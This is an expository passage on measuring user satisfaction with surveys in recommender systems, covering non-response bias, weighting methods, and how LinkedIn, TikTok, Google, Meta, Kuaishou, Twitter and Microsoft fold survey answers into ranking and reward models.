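Drawing views at random is also not the same as drawing people at random. Duan, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Scalable Online Survey Framework*, worked through this problem at LinkedIn, the professional network, where some surveys follow an action such as a search. If the company surveys a share *r* of the people who took the action each day, then someone who does so on *n* days in a month has a chance of

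1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

of getting the survey. At *r* = 1%, a person who searches on one day has a 1% chance and a person who searches on twenty days has an 18% chance. LinkedIn's solution was to make people eligible only the first time they took the action in a month. The price is that most surveys go out in the first days of the month, when a single news event can colour the results.

Rest periods between surveys cause the opposite bias. After emailing a member any survey, LinkedIn waited 30 days before sending another, and 90 days before repeating the same one. Under simple random sampling, the most active members are drawn soonest and then become ineligible for 90 days, which leaves a growing share of occasional visitors in the pool. LinkedIn therefore assigned all members at random to fixed groups, many more than 90, and surveyed one group a day, so that everyone's rest period would be over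 before their group was surveyed again.

### The price of an answer

Kuaishou shows its questionnaire on about 0.5% of video views, and users click on fewer than 2% of the questionnaires. Multiplying the two gives

0.005 × 0.02 = 0.0001

so fewer than one view in 10,000 yields an answer. A billion views would produce five million questionnaires and under 100,000 answers, spread over a huge number of videos. Almost every video gets none.

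Surveys in recommender systems usually get few responses. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020) reports a response rate of roughly 2% in a large Google recommender. LinkedIn's in-app survey got about 0.6%, and MovieLens members answered 1.2% of their prompts. Goodwill towards research doesn't seem to help much. POPROX, a news recommender that universities run for experiments, emails its subscribers a short weekly survey. Higley, Burke and colleagues report very low engagement with it in *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025), and are considering whether to pay for answers. They also found little guidance on raising response rates, because most of the research on this in commercial settings is unpublished.

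When a platform surveys people more often, the surveys take up more space that could have held articles or advertisements, and they push everything else down the screen. LinkedIn measured the effect by comparing members who were eligible for a survey with members who were not. Duan and colleagues report consistent short-term drops in business metrics but do not give their size. With long enough rest periods between surveys, the drops disappeared in the medium and long term.

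In *Not Now, Ask Later*, Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein (2021) tested the effect of prompting users more or less often, though not on a recommender. They studied HabitLab, a browser extension that helps people spend less time on sites such as Facebook and YouTube. A prompt let users choose how strict the extension should be on that visit. In a 528-day experiment, they randomly assigned 1,108 users to see the prompt on none, a quarter, half or all of their visits.

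Users who saw the prompt on a quarter of their visits abandoned the extension at a 22% lower rate than users who saw it every time (hazard ratio 0.78, 95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.92). Users who never saw it left about as fast as those who always did. Kovacs and colleagues think an occasional prompt reminded people of the tool and gave them a sense of control. The time spent answering does not explain why users left, since the median answer took 1.55 seconds and visits lasted about as long with the prompt as without it. Many users still complained that they had uninstalled the extension because the constant prompts annoyed them.

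Asking less often also lost little information. In a simulation on the same data, prompting users at most once an hour would have been enough to predict their next choice with 96.1% accuracy, and prompting them at most once a week would have given 92.8%. HabitLab users had installed the extension to be interrupted, and the question was the same every time, so a video app should not copy these numbers. The experiment still makes it plausible that the best frequency is low but above zero.

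Survey fatigue distorts people's answers as well as lowering the response rate. As the meeting survey stayed in use, fewer people responded, and more of those who did gave four or five stars. Among people with similar numbers of past surveys, five-star ratings on both questions fell by 1.6% once seven days had passed since their last survey. The effect is small but worrying, because high ratings from tired users can be mistaken for satisfaction.

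### When the silent differ from the rest

A low response rate does harm mainly when the people who answer differ from everyone else. The resulting error is called non-response bias. Suppose an app has 1,000 heavy users, of whom 80% are satisfied, and 1,000 light users, of whom 50% are satisfied, so overall satisfaction is 65%. The app surveys everyone, and 4% of the heavy users and 1% of the light users answer.

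| Group | Users | Answers | Satisfied answers | Weight per answer | Weighted answers | Weighted satisfied answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 1,000 | 40 | 32 | 25 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Light | 1,000 | 10 | 5 | 100 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Total | 2,000 | 50 | 37 | | 2,000 | 1,300 |

The raw result is 37 out of 50, or 74%. Inverse propensity weighting divides each answer by the probability that it was given. A heavy user's answer has a 4% chance of being given, so it counts 1/0.04 = 25 times. A light user's has a 1% chance, so it counts 1/0.01 = 100 times. These weights represent each group at its true size, and the result is 1,300 out of 2,000, or 65%.

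Duan and colleagues give a formula for the size of the bias. If *r* is the response rate, the true average differs from the respondents' average by

(1 − *r*) × (average of the silent − average of the respondents)

In the example, 2.5% of users answer, and 64.8% of those who don't answer are satisfied. The satisfaction rate among all users therefore differs from the survey's 74% by 0.975 × (64.8 − 74), or about −9 points. When the response rate *r* is low, 1 − *r* is close to one and the bias is almost the whole gap between the two groups. Surveying ten times as many people at the same response rates would shrink the margin of error but not the bias, and the raw result would still be 74%.

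LinkedIn asked members how likely they were to recommend the product, from 0 to 10, and calculated a net score by subtracting the percentage who answered 0 to 6 from the percentage who answered 9 or 10. Active job seekers responded six times as often as other members (0.96% against 0.16%), and their net score was 22.1 points higher. Weighting the responses by job-seeking status and activity lowered the net score by 6.5 points in the United States and 10.9 in Germany, but by only 0.6 in India.

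Duan and colleagues chose those two characteristics because, of all the pairs they tried, these usually changed the score the most. However, a large correction is not necessarily accurate. The same pair ranked first in almost every country, which is somewhat reassuring, but the researchers acknowledge that they do not know how much bias remains.

Weighting also makes results less stable. If one more of the ten light users in the example had happened to be satisfied, the weighted result would have risen from 65% to 70%. One more satisfied heavy user would have added only 1.25 points. Christakopoulou and colleagues therefore limit how large a weight can get. Capping the app's weights at 50 would make the estimate steadier but incorrect, at 70% instead of 65%.

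In a recommender, whether someone answers a survey depends on the video and the situation as well as the person, so Google trained one neural network to predict both the rating and whether the user would respond. Since 98% of surveys go unanswered, a model could look accurate by always predicting no response. The researchers therefore trained the part that predicts responses on equal numbers of answered and ignored surveys, then rescaled its predictions to match the true response rate. In live tests, ranking with the weighted model reduced dissatisfying experiences, especially among people who seldom respond.

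Randomised experiments also have this problem. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) points out that a platform can randomly assign people to the old or new version of a product, but people in both groups still choose whether to answer the survey. A redesign that annoys people will look worse than it is if the annoyance makes them more likely to respond, and better if it makes them less likely to.

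### What weighting cannot repair

The example worked because, within each group, the people who answered were as satisfied as those who didn't. Suppose instead that dissatisfied users are less likely to answer. Among the heavy users, 36 of the 800 satisfied ones and 4 of the 200 dissatisfied ones answer. Among the light users, 8 of the 500 satisfied ones and 2 of the 500 dissatisfied ones answer.

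The response rates are still 4% and 1%, so the app would calculate the same weights as before. But now 90% of the heavy respondents and 80% of the light respondents are satisfied. The raw result is 88% and the weighted result is 85%, while the true figure is still 65%. Weighting has removed only 3 points of a 23-point error, and the app couldn't detect the remaining 20 points from the response rates.

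*Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018) suggests that ratings can miss a large share of dissatisfied customers. The researchers trained a model to infer ratings from customer-service chat logs, then applied it to conversations that customers had not rated. Customers who gave ratings were mostly positive, but most of those who didn't were probably dissatisfied. The model learned only from customers who gave ratings, so this evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive.

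Nonresponse may also bias the results in the opposite direction. Google found that response rates rose with satisfaction, whereas Duan and colleagues warn that people who dislike a redesign are especially likely to speak up. A platform therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming that people who don't answer are unhappy. Bakhshi and colleagues weighted their answers until respondents matched the wider population on age, region, time on the platform and activity. But two people of the same age and habits can still differ in how they felt about a video and in whether they answered. The only sure remedy is to reach some of the nonrespondents another way, which costs more than another prompt.

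### TikTok's two surveys

*USM* (Unbiased Survey Modeling; Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes two surveys that TikTok shows between videos in the feed. The satisfaction survey offers "I like it", "Neither like nor dislike it" and "I don't like it". The inappropriateness survey asks whether a video is suitable for TikTok. Anyone who answers "no" or "only for 18+" gets a second page of possible reasons, including sexually suggestive, disgusting, hateful, violent, spammy and uninteresting. TikTok matched the reasons to its own safety guidelines, so users choose among categories the company had already drawn up.

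A single neural network uses information about the user, the video and the video's creator to estimate a separate probability for each answer it is trained to predict. For the satisfaction survey, it predicts "I don't like it", and both other answers count as the opposite. Because the model doesn't distinguish a neutral answer from a positive one, it learns which videos to avoid but not which ones people love. The predictions are added to the weighted sum that makes up the ranking score, alongside those for likes, shares and follows. Yu and colleagues do not disclose the weights. The system usually shows the user the eight to ten videos with the highest scores.

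A second network, the survey-submit model, predicts the probability that a user who sees a survey will complete it. One of its most important inputs is how many surveys the person has completed before. When TikTok trains the first network, it weights each answer by the inverse of this probability. This is the same method as in the example of the heavy and light users, but the weight is calculated separately for each person and video.

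The researchers measured accuracy by the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen complaint than to a randomly chosen answer without one. Guessing would achieve 0.5. Weighting raised the figure from 0.742 to 0.766 for the satisfaction survey, and also raised it for the questions about sexual and inappropriate content. In the quarter of cases to which the submit model gave the lowest probability of an answer, the figure for the satisfaction survey rose from 0.71 to 0.855. Even after weighting, the model predicted 46% fewer complaints about sexual content in this quarter than users made. Everyone in the test eventually answered, so the results provide little evidence about people who never do.

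In live experiments, the weighted model reduced the share of survey answers in which viewers called a video sexual by 1.44%, and the share in which they called one inappropriate by 3.53%. When Yu and colleagues also weighted the answers they used to measure the result, the first reduction was 3.9%. They take the larger figure as confirmation of the method. But the same submit model supplied the weights for training and measurement, so any error in it would affect both.

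After TikTok launched the system, reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57% and "inappropriate" survey answers by 2.06%. These are relative changes, so 1,000 dislikes would become about 974. The falls in reports and dislikes are the best evidence that the system works, because people report and dislike videos using buttons, so those counts don't depend on who fills in surveys. TikTok set out to reduce complaints and did, but none of the three figures shows that people liked the remaining videos more. A separate change to the first network's design, tested without the weighting, cut dislikes by 0.81% and raised long-term retention by 0.01%.

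Yu and colleagues say they have not yet solved the problem of random answers. Weighting can make it worse, because a careless tap from someone who rarely responds may count as much as several considered answers from people who respond often.

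## Turning a few answers into a score for every item

A satisfaction model predicts what a user would say about a video nobody has asked them about, using data the platform already holds, such as the user's history and the video's topic. It can learn from other people's answers that viewers who watch celebrity gossip to the end are often dissatisfied, but it has no way to learn that one of those viewers watched because they went to school with the celebrity.

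Platforms differ in how deeply they build these predictions into the ranking. The simplest design adds a predicted answer to the ranking score, and the most thorough trains the ranking model itself on the answers.

### From an extra prediction to a reward

YouTube had a system of the simpler kind by 2019. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that predicts several competing outcomes for each video, grouped into engagement, such as clicks, and satisfaction, such as likes and ratings. The outcomes share a set of small networks called experts, and each outcome has a "gate" that sets how much each expert contributes. Predictions of satisfaction can therefore use what the experts have learned from clicks while weighting it differently. Cunningham and colleagues report that the satisfaction outcomes include survey answers, and that YouTube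 said in 2021 it had trained a model to predict possible answers "for everyone".

Google then used predicted satisfaction to train a recommender by reinforcement learning, in which software learns which choices lead to the highest total reward. In the system that Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*, introduced, the total reward for recommending an item at step *t* is

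*R*ₜ = *r*ₜ + *γr*ₜ₊₁ + *γ*²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

Here *r*ₜ is the immediate reward, and *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. So an item gets credit for both the first click and what the user does afterwards.

The immediate reward combines the user's engagement with the predicted survey answer, and whether the system adds or multiplies them changes the relative rewards of different items. In the first example, clip A has a predicted satisfaction of 0.3 and clip B has 0.7. If the user watches both to the end, each gets an engagement reward of 1. Adding the two parts gives rewards of 1.3 for A and 1.7 for B, so B's reward is about 1.3 times A's. Multiplying them gives 0.3 and 0.7, so B's reward is about 2.3 times A's. With multiplication, a clip with a predicted satisfaction of 0 also gets no reward, however long people watch it.

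*Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, the conference version (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), reports live tests of the new recommender against one that Google had rewarded only for engagement. The new one recommended more satisfying items and fewer unsatisfying ones, and users had significantly more satisfying experiences.

### Why ordinary training drowns the answers

A neural network learns through small corrections to its parameters, the numbers it calculates with. For each example, the training procedure compares the network's prediction with what actually happened and shifts the parameters in the direction that would have reduced the error. The gradient gives this direction.

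At Kuaishou, every view produces a watch time, but fewer than one in 10,000 produces an answer. If both kinds of data train the same parameters, each correction from an answer is outnumbered by more than 10,000 from watch time. An answer adds little if it agrees with the watch time, and if it disagrees, as when someone watches a video to the end but is dissatisfied with it, the corrections from watch time soon cancel the one from the answer.

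Counting each answer 10,000 times to make up for how few there are would give a single careless tap as much weight as 10,000 views, and the network might memorise a few people's answers instead of learning a pattern. Li and colleagues also warn that training the main model directly on so few answers can make it unstable, especially when it updates continuously.

Engineers therefore train separate parameters on the survey answers. In Google's recommender, the part of the network that predicts satisfaction uses descriptions of users and items that the rest of the network has learned from engagement. Its gradient doesn't flow back into the rest of the network, so the survey answers change only the parameters of the part that predicts satisfaction.

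### Meta's thin layer

Meta's User True Interest Survey model, described in January 2026, sits on top of a finished ranking model. Every day Meta asks a random sample of Facebook users to rate from 1 to 5 how well the video they have just seen matches their interests. It weights the answers to correct for sampling and non-response, then reduces them to two classes. Using only two classes removes some noise but loses the difference between a lukewarm yes and an enthusiastic one.

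The new layer takes in the main model's existing predictions about how the user will react to a video, along with some added information about behaviour, content and interests. It outputs the probability that the user would call the video a good match. A layer this small can learn from thousands of answers because it only has to learn which combinations of predictions tend to go with a yes, not what a video is about or who likes what. The drawback is that it misses differences the main model misses. If two videos have identical inputs, they get the same score, even if users would rate them very differently.

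Meta uses the result both to rank videos and to gather them. In late ranking, it enters the final formula, where a high predicted match gives a video a modest boost and a low one demotes it. But late ranking can only reorder videos the system has already gathered, which may not include a good video on an obscure hobby. Meta therefore also uses the survey model to re-rank the interests it has recorded for each user, so that the search for candidates brings in more videos on subjects people say they care about. It also trains some of its retrieval models, which gather the candidates, to imitate the layer's predictions.

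Meta compared the layer with an older rule for inferring interests. Accuracy, the share of all predictions that were right, rose from 59.5% to 71.5%. Precision, the share of predicted matches that users confirmed, rose from 48.3% to 63.2%. Recall, the share of real matches that the method found, rose from 45.4% to 66.1%. Together these figures imply that users called about 39% of the videos a match, which makes it possible to work out roughly what happened in every 1,000 answers:

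| Per 1,000 answers | Older rule | Survey model | Predicting "no match" every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted matches | 369 | 411 | 0 |
| Predicted matches that users confirmed | 178 | 260 | 0 |
| Real matches missed | 215 | 133 | 393 |
| Correct predictions | about 595 | about 715 | 607 |

Predicting "no match" every time would have been right slightly more often than the older rule. The survey model clearly beats both, but both are weak baselines. The comparison does not measure how much the survey answers add to the main model's own predictions, which are probably a much better guide to interests than the rule.

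The live test is more informative because it changed what people saw. Among more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. These are relative changes, so if 40 answers in 100 had been high before, about 42 would be high afterwards. Total engagement also rose by 5.2%, and violations of the platform's content rules fell by 0.34%. Because Meta trained the layer to predict survey answers, some improvement in those answers was to be expected, but it does show that the predictions are still useful when Meta uses them to choose what people see. Bakhshi and colleagues describe a similar model that Meta built for the "likely to return" question.

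### Kuaishou's second path

Li and colleagues object to training a satisfaction model separately and then plugging it into the ranking, because such a model adapts slowly to new answers. Their system, EASQ, trains the ranking model on the answers as they arrive.

The ranking model starts from *x*, a list of numbers that describes the user and a candidate video. A large matrix *W*₀ turns *x* into an internal description *h*, and EASQ adds a second, much smaller route that produces an adjustment *g*:

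*h* = *W*₀*x*

*g* = *BAx*

*A* and *B* are thin matrices. If *W*₀ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers. If *A* has 8 rows and 1,000 columns, and *B* has 1,000 rows and 8 columns, they contain 16,000 numbers in total, so they need far fewer examples to train. This technique is called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, and is commonly used to fine-tune language models.

The model then splits into two paths, one for behaviour and one for satisfaction:

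input to the main path = *h* + frozen(*g*)

input to the satisfaction path = frozen(*h*) + *g*

"Frozen" means that a path uses these numbers but its gradient cannot change them. The main path can therefore use what *A* and *B* have learned from the answers, but training on watch time and clicks cannot overwrite it. Likewise, a few odd answers cannot damage *W*₀. Each path has its own experts. The main path produces *ŷ*, the score that orders the feed, and the satisfaction path produces *ŝ*, which is higher for videos the user is more likely to call satisfying.

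Training reduces a "loss", a number that grows as the predictions get worse. EASQ has three losses, and two of them have the same form:

*L*(main) = −Σ log *σ*(*ŷ*ᵢ − *ŷ*ⱼ)

*L*(satisfaction) = −Σ log *σ*(*ŝ*ᵢ − *ŝ*ⱼ)

The first sum (Σ) covers pairs of videos in which the user's behaviour favoured video *i* over video *j*, and the second covers pairs in which the user's questionnaire answers did. The function *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the favoured video scores 2 points higher than the other, the pair adds 0.13 to the loss, but if it scores 2 points lower, the pair adds 2.13.

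So far the answers affect the feed only through *g*. The third loss applies them directly to the main score:

*L*(preference) = −log *σ*(*β* × [log(*ŷ*⁺/*ŝ*⁺) − log(*ŷ*⁻/*ŝ*⁻)])

The plus sign marks the video with the better answer and the minus sign the one with the worse answer. The constant *β* is 0.1. The loss treats *ŝ* as fixed, so it changes only the main path. The formula comes from direct preference optimisation, a method for training language models on human comparisons. In that method, *ŝ* would come from a frozen older copy of the model, which keeps the new one from drifting too far. Kuaishou's model updates continuously, so a frozen copy would soon be out of date, and Li and colleagues take *ŝ* from the satisfaction path instead.

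Suppose the main path scores the satisfying video 0.6 and the dissatisfying one 0.8, while the satisfaction path scores them 0.9 and 0.3. The expression in square brackets is log(0.6/0.9) − log(0.8/0.3) = −1.39, and the loss is 0.76. If the main path gave the same scores as the satisfaction path, the expression would be zero and the loss would be 0.69. The pull on the main path is proportional to 1 − *σ*(*β* × the expression), which would fall only from 0.53 to 0.50. With *β* this small, the satisfaction path hardly affects the strength of the pull, so the loss mainly pulls the main score steadily towards the videos with better answers.

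The total is

*L*(total) = *L*(main) + *λ*₁*L*(satisfaction) + *λ*₂*L*(preference)

where *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ are weights that Kuaishou chooses. Only *ŷ* orders the feed, so the final score has no separate satisfaction term like the one with weight *w* in the example of the two clips. Much of the role of *w* passes to *λ*₂. Raising it improved the results up to a point and then made them worse, because the answers began to crowd out what the model had learned from behaviour. For an outsider, this weight is even harder to inspect than *w*, because it affects the model only during training.

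### Does deeper integration pay?

Li and colleagues tested EASQ on logged answers from two settings on the platform. They counted how often the video each model ranked first was one the user had called satisfying. The rates were 47.7% and 51.1% for EASQ, 43.8% and 47.0% for a model that used the answers as extra training data for the ranking, and 44.6% and 44.9% for a version of Google's method. The gap between the first two models is the best available measure of how much ordinary training loses. Kuaishou's engineers rebuilt the rival methods on their own ranking model, so Google's own version might do better on Google's data.

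A live test followed, with 5.1% of the traffic for seven days:

| Change against the existing model | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Videos forwarded | +2.18% | +2.05% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.04% | +0.04% |

Satisfaction and engagement both rose a little. Li and colleagues see the longer watch time as a sign of "sustained user value", but a week is too short to establish that, and the two-selves model shows how watch time can rise while value falls. The better answers are stronger evidence of satisfaction in the moment.

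Removing any part of EASQ made its predictions worse. Removing the low-rank matrices hurt predictions of both behaviour and satisfaction the most. Replacing the groups of experts with a single one also hurt, as did dropping the preference loss. The satisfaction path worked best with fewer experts than the main path, probably because there were too few answers to train more.

The companies asked different questions and started from different rankings, so we can't tell from these smaller gains and Meta's 5.4% which design is better. Meta's layer is easier to inspect, retrain and switch off. A platform with few answers would have good reason to start with it.

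### Anchoring value on one trusted signal

A platform can also do without survey answers if it has at least one explicit signal that it trusts. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, tried this on Twitter's notifications about tweets. They treated whether a user values a notification as a hidden yes-or-no variable. They chose the "See less often" button as their "anchor" and assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value. They also assumed that users value half of all notifications.

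In the simplest version of the method, users press the button on a random share of the notifications they don't value. The pressed notifications are then a fair sample of all the unvalued ones, and the evidence that any behaviour gives about value follows from a comparison:

P(valued, given the behaviour) = 1 − 0.5 × (how common the behaviour is among pressed notifications) / (how common it is among all notifications)

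Suppose users reply to 4% of all notifications but to only 1% of the pressed ones. The probability that a user values a notification they reply to is then 1 − 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.88. Suppose also that they click on 20% of all notifications but on 30% of the pressed ones, because people often look at a tweet before deciding they want fewer like it. The same formula gives 1 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.25, so a click would count as evidence that the user doesn't value the notification.

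Milli and colleagues ran into this problem with the real data. Their first realistic model left out the link between opening a tweet and pressing the button, and most behaviours lowered the probability of value from its starting point of 0.5. Adding the link put this right:

| Behaviour | Probability of value without the link | With the link |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking on the notification | 0.32 | 0.65 |
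| Watching the video | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Following a link in the tweet | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| Replying | 0.57 | 0.93 |

The corrected model compares clicked notifications only with each other, so it can estimate how actions after a click relate to value, but it needs other data to do this for the click itself. Milli and colleagues compared notifications that Twitter's algorithm had chosen with others sent at random, and assumed that users valued half of the chosen ones and none of the random ones. If users clicked on 20% of the chosen notifications and 14% of the random ones, the probability that a user valued a notification they clicked on would be 1 − 0.5 × 14/20 = 0.65.

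The value of a click therefore depends on the assumption that the algorithm's choices are better than random ones. If Twitter had trained the algorithm to attract clicks, the extra clicks might be unrelated to value. Milli and colleagues acknowledge this and say the method is suitable only for a rough estimate.

Their approach can still capture things that a weighted sum would miss. A long stay in the app was strong evidence of value if the user had entered through the notification (0.91), but not if the user was already in the app when they clicked on it (0.64). Engineers also don't have to set a weight for every action by hand, which X still does in its published formula.

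Milli and colleagues built their measure because engagement and value differ, so they did not judge it by whether engagement rose. They list five kinds of evidence that could support it, drawn from standards for psychological tests. They tested one of these, whether the behaviours came out in a sensible order. Another is whether the measure predicts users' survey answers. A platform that adopts the method would therefore still have reason to survey people, though checking a measure takes far fewer answers than training one.

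### When the same click means different things

Anchoring gives each behaviour the same meaning for everyone, an assumption that interaction-grounded learning drops. AIhub's *Learning personalized reward functions with interaction grounded learning IGL* (2023) illustrates the idea with a dog that wags its tail because it is excited about dinner and a cat that does so because it is outraged by its food. A system that had learned what tail-wagging means from dogs would mistake the cat's outrage for approval and keep serving it the same food.

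Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)*, assume that a user is satisfied, indifferent or dissatisfied, and that each user expresses these states in the same way for all content. They train a model to infer from a user's reaction which item the user saw. An indifferent reaction helps little because the user reacts to most items that way, so a reaction that depends strongly on the item suggests that the user cared about it.

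Suppose an app shows one of ten images at random, so that each has a 10% chance. If the user's reaction raises the probability of the image actually shown above 20%, the method concludes that the user was not indifferent. The factor of two comes from a further assumption, that users are indifferent to more than half of what they see at random. By Bayes' rule,

P(item, given indifference) = P(indifference, given item) × P(item) / P(indifference)

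The first factor on the right is at most 1 and the last is more than 0.5, so the result is always less than twice P(item).

This step can detect that a user cared, but not whether the user was pleased or annoyed. To tell the two apart, the method needs a signal that is definitely negative, such as a dislike. An earlier version without the third state sometimes optimized for dislikes as if they were praise. On a Microsoft image service with hundreds of millions of users, that version raised dislikes by 34% compared with the existing recommender.

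The three-state version did about as well as the existing recommender, whose reward Microsoft's engineers had designed by hand. Its estimated dislikes were 7% higher, with a 95% interval from 25% lower to 27% higher. Microsoft Research's *Inferring rewards through interaction* says the new method "outperforms" the hand-designed reward, but Maghakian and colleagues call the two equivalent in their own results. Equal performance is still useful because the new method doesn't need hand-tuning. The method also clearly beat a recommender that learned from clicks alone. In a separate comparison, dislikes were 0.92 for the new method and 1.31 for the click-only one on the same scale.

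The assumption that a person's reactions mean the same thing for all content is doubtful. In a simulation with Facebook news posts, Maghakian and colleagues treated the "angry" reaction as definitely negative. But a reader may be angry about a corruption scandal and still be glad to have read about it. They acknowledge that feedback can depend on content, but say that allowing for every such dependence would make the problem unsolvable.

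Both methods replace many survey answers with one explicit signal from a button. That brings back the selection problem that random surveys avoid.

### How well a model can predict an answer

Cunningham and colleagues describe a workshop with seven platforms, five of which already used item surveys. One reported that its models' predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's answers, though higher correlations were possible in some cases. A correlation of 0.2 is low, since it means the predictions account for only 4% (0.2²) of the variation in the answers.

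Such a model can still improve a ranking, because the system chooses from so many candidates. If predictions and answers both follow a bell curve, the tenth of items with the highest predictions will get answers that average 0.2 × 1.75 = 0.35 standard deviations above the mean. On a five-point scale with a standard deviation of one point, that is about a third of a point. Perfect predictions would gain 1.75 points. (A ranker that always picks the highest predictions will also tend to pick items the model overrates.)

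Noise in the answers accounts for part of the gap. MovieLens members who rated the same film twice gave the same number of stars only about half the time. If two answers from the same person about the same video had a correlation of 0.5, even a model that predicted the person's lasting opinion perfectly could reach a correlation of only √0.5, or about 0.71, with either answer.

A weak model also needs a larger weight, as in the example of the two clips. If its predictions are well calibrated and have a correlation of 0.2 with people's answers, they vary only a fifth as much as the answers do. A platform that sets the weight based on how much the answers vary will therefore set it too low.

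Meta's and TikTok's figures look better than 0.2. Meta's accuracy, precision and recall imply a correlation of about 0.41 between its yes-or-no predictions and users' yes-or-no answers, up from 0.14 for the older rule. In the satisfaction survey, TikTok's final model gave a complaint a higher score than another answer 77% of the time. But these figures come from different questions and measures of success, and they reflect both how well a model predicts which *people* tend to complain and how well it predicts which *videos* a given person will complain about. Only the second ability can improve the order of that person's feed.

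Yu and colleagues had too few answers from any one TikTok user to measure the second ability directly, so they used likes, shares, dislikes and reports as substitutes. Within a single user's feed, the model ordered videos correctly 72% of the time for satisfaction. For sexual content it did so 68% of the time, compared with 80% for survey answers across all users. When they blanked out features to see which the model relied on most, the top three were language, region and device. These facts about the user barely change within one feed, so they can affect its order only in combination with facts about the videos.

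Accuracy also varies by user and by subject. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that the same model might predict answers about cats and answers about politics with very different accuracy. Platforms may need to survey more people about the subjects on which the model does badly.

A newer approach uses a language model to reason about a person's behavior and judge whether they were satisfied. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) applies this to AI-written overviews in search results, using interaction logs and explicit satisfaction scores from a user study and a commercial search engine. The researchers reward the model for good intermediate reasoning as well as correct judgments. This might help when an action is ambiguous. For example, someone may leave a search page quickly because the overview answered their question or because it was useless.

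### The answers that disagree with behaviour

Kuaishou judges its questionnaire by how well the answers agree with users' behaviour, but an answer is most useful when it disagrees, as when someone watches a video to the end and then taps "Dissatisfied".

Suppose that behaviour alone correctly predicts 80 out of 100 answers. The other 20 are the reason for asking, but they include careless taps. If ten of the 100 people tap at random, about five will contradict their behaviour, so about a quarter of the disagreements are noise. Measuring agreement doesn't separate these five from the other 15. A platform that adjusted its questionnaire until answers and behaviour agreed as closely as possible would therefore remove the useful disagreements along with the noise.

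Agreement is still a sensible first test, because answers unrelated to behaviour would probably be random. Li and colleagues call it a test of convergent validity, which they define as a strong correlation between related measures that still keep "clear conceptual boundaries". They tested the correlation but didn't check whether the measures were conceptually distinct.

Christakopoulou and colleagues compared more than two million survey answers with the share of each video that people watched. People tended to watch more of the videos they rated higher. But the share watched varied widely within each rating, and people who had watched the same share of a video often rated it very differently. Completion alone is therefore a poor substitute for asking. The ratings also correlated highly with likes, dislikes and dismissals, so a model that uses all of these signals may need the survey less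 than the completion figures suggest.

Testing whether the disagreements are predictable gives better evidence. One person's careless tap cannot help predict another person's answer. So if adding some people's answers to a model trained on behaviour improves its predictions of other answers, at least some of the disagreements follow a pattern. Li and colleagues report that adding the questionnaire improved a behaviour-based model in this way, but they publish detailed results only for models that use the answers.

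Even a predictable disagreement could come from a shared habit of answering, such as praising documentaries because people wish they enjoyed them. A satisfaction model will learn that habit too, and will predict new answers more accurately as a result. To find out whether the answers match what people think on reflection, a platform would have to compare them with something outside the survey, such as what the same people say about the same videos a month later.

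## Whether survey-based ranking pays off over the long run

Platforms most often check their surveys against whether people come back. Return visits are easy to count, and the business depends on them. But a ranking that brings people back may not leave them better off, and most of the public evidence covers only return visits.

Bakhshi and colleagues at Meta published the fullest public study of how survey answers relate to whether users return. It examines the "likely to return" question, a measure they call "Retentive Relevance". They chose a question about the future because of a psychological theory that people's intentions predict their behavior well.

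### Predicting who returns tomorrow

Bakhshi and colleagues first used their surveys from 18 countries to test whether a user's answer helps predict their behaviour the next day. A user counted as returning if they watched more than a minimal number of videos that day, so opening the app by accident did not count.

The baseline model already used 28 days of the user's activity, what they had done that day, how they had reacted to the video, the video's topic, and the user's age group and time on the platform. The researchers then added the answer to one survey question at a time. In the table, "right order" is the chance that the model gives a higher score to someone who returned than to someone who didn't.

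| Information used | Accuracy, all users | Right order, all users | Accuracy, users with little history | Right order, users with little history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 78.0% | 0.830 | 73.0% | 0.630 |
| With "likely to return" | 83.0% | 0.860 | 76.0% | 0.700 |
| With "worth your time" | 78.0% | 0.828 | 73.2% | 0.632 |
| With "match your interests" | 78.2% | 0.838 | 73.1% | 0.635 |

Five points is a large gain in accuracy from one survey answer about one video. Among users with little history, answering "very likely" raised the predicted chance that they would return by 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, share or comment did.

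Some of that gain may have little to do with the video. Someone who is about to go on holiday or has decided to quit the app may answer "unlikely" regardless of what they just watched. Such answers help a model predict who will return, but they don't help it rank videos for one person. The prediction test can't distinguish them from answers that reflect an opinion of the video.

### Two weeks in the live feed

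To use the answers in ranking, Meta trained a simple model to predict the probability *p* that a user would say "likely" or "very likely" about a video. It left neutral answers out of the training data because they made the predictions worse. The prediction then changes the video's score only when the model is fairly confident:

- If *p* is above 0.76, the score rises by a fixed amount *α*.
- If *p* is below 0.38, the score falls by *β* × (0.38 − *p*).
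- Otherwise the score stays the same.

Meta does not disclose *α* and *β*. If they were 0.05 and 0.5, a video with a *p* of 0.80 would gain 0.05, one with 0.60 would keep its score, and one with 0.18 would lose 0.10. The boost is the same at 0.77 as at 0.99, but the demotion grows as *p* falls. Bakhshi and colleagues set the upper threshold so that 80% of the boosted videos would deserve the boost. They accepted 60% for demotions, so the user would have wanted more of about four in ten demoted videos. Many of those probably lose little, since a video just under the threshold is hardly demoted.

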